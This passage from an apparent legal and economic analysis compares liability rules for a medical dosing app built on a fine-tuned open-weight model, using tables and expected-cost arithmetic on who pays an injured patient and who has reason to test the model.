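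The patient could also sue in Europe and America at the same time. An American claim might reach assets that a French judgment could not, but it would require another set of lawyers and experts. The two courts might reach different conclusions about the same weights, with a French court blaming the app's design and an American jury blaming the fine-tuning.

Getting evidence is a better reason to go to an American court, and it does not require a second lawsuit over the injury. Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code lets American courts order companies in their districts to hand over evidence for use abroad. The patient could seek the American company's training records under this law for use in France, and the German firm could do the same for its recourse claim in Germany.

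A single breach can also lead to both a penalty and a presumption of defect. If the German firm ignored the medical device rules on foreseeable risks, German authorities could penalise it and order it to withdraw the app. The patient could use the same breach to make the court presume a defect, because those rules exist to prevent this sort of injury. The Chinese firm might be fined for not having a copyright policy, but that breach would not help the patient, because such a policy does not protect anyone from a wrong dose.

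| Overlap | Benefit to the patient | Repeated work |
|---|---|---|
| One firm is provider of the model and the app | Little | Two sets of documents and two authorities |
| Maker and modifier both assess systemic risk | Some, if new tests find a lost safeguard | Assessments of parts that have not changed |
| Maker and importer are both liable | Another firm that can pay | Some insurance for the same loss |
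| Lawsuits in Europe and America | Access to more assets | Lawyers, experts and possibly conflicting judgments |
| A breach brings a penalty and a presumption of defect | An easier claim | Very little, if the court can use the regulator's findings |

### The four views applied to the same facts

The views differ on who should pay the patient. The comparison below uses the version with free open weights and a simple form of each rule, in which nobody else has to pay. Many supporters would accept exceptions.

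| Preferred rule | Who pays the patient | What the patient can expect to collect | Who has reason to prevent the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model maker answers | The Chinese firm | Perhaps nothing, if its assets are in China | The Chinese firm |
| Whoever changed the model answers | The American company, and perhaps the person in Japan | The full loss if an American court enforces the judgment and the company can pay | The American company |
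| The firm using the model answers | The German firm, and the clinic if careless | The full loss if either can pay | The German firm and the clinic |
| The patient may claim from any liable firm | Usually the German firm first | The full loss if any liable firm can pay | The German firm, and the American company if recourse works |

On these facts, the maker rule works worst. The Chinese firm could have run the kidney test before release and found only 20 errors, so even a careful maker might have released the model. The American company would have seen the number rise to 300. The German firm would have found 165 errors in its own app for about €2,000, and could have added a kidney check or chosen another model.

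The takeover rule assigns responsibility to the right firm, but the patient has to prove which change caused the fault and then collect the money abroad. The patient has an easier claim if the firm using the model is liable, but the American company then has little reason to improve its training data. Joint liability gives it some incentive to do so. If the chance of this injury is one in a hundred, the expected loss is €10,000. Suppose a court would split the loss equally between the American and German firms, and the German firm had an even chance of collecting the American company's share. The American company's expected cost would be €10,000 × ½ × ½ = €2,500, which is more than the €2,000 price of a test.

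A fault from pretraining would change the comparison. Suppose the base model got 300 doses wrong and 300 app firms used it, each with an expected loss of €10,000. The maker could prevent the total loss of €3,000,000 by spending €500,000 on retraining, but this would save it money only if it expected to pay more than a sixth of that total in claims. A Chinese firm that gives its weights away and has no European assets might well expect to pay less and choose not to retrain, while the same firm selling API access in Europe would have more to lose.
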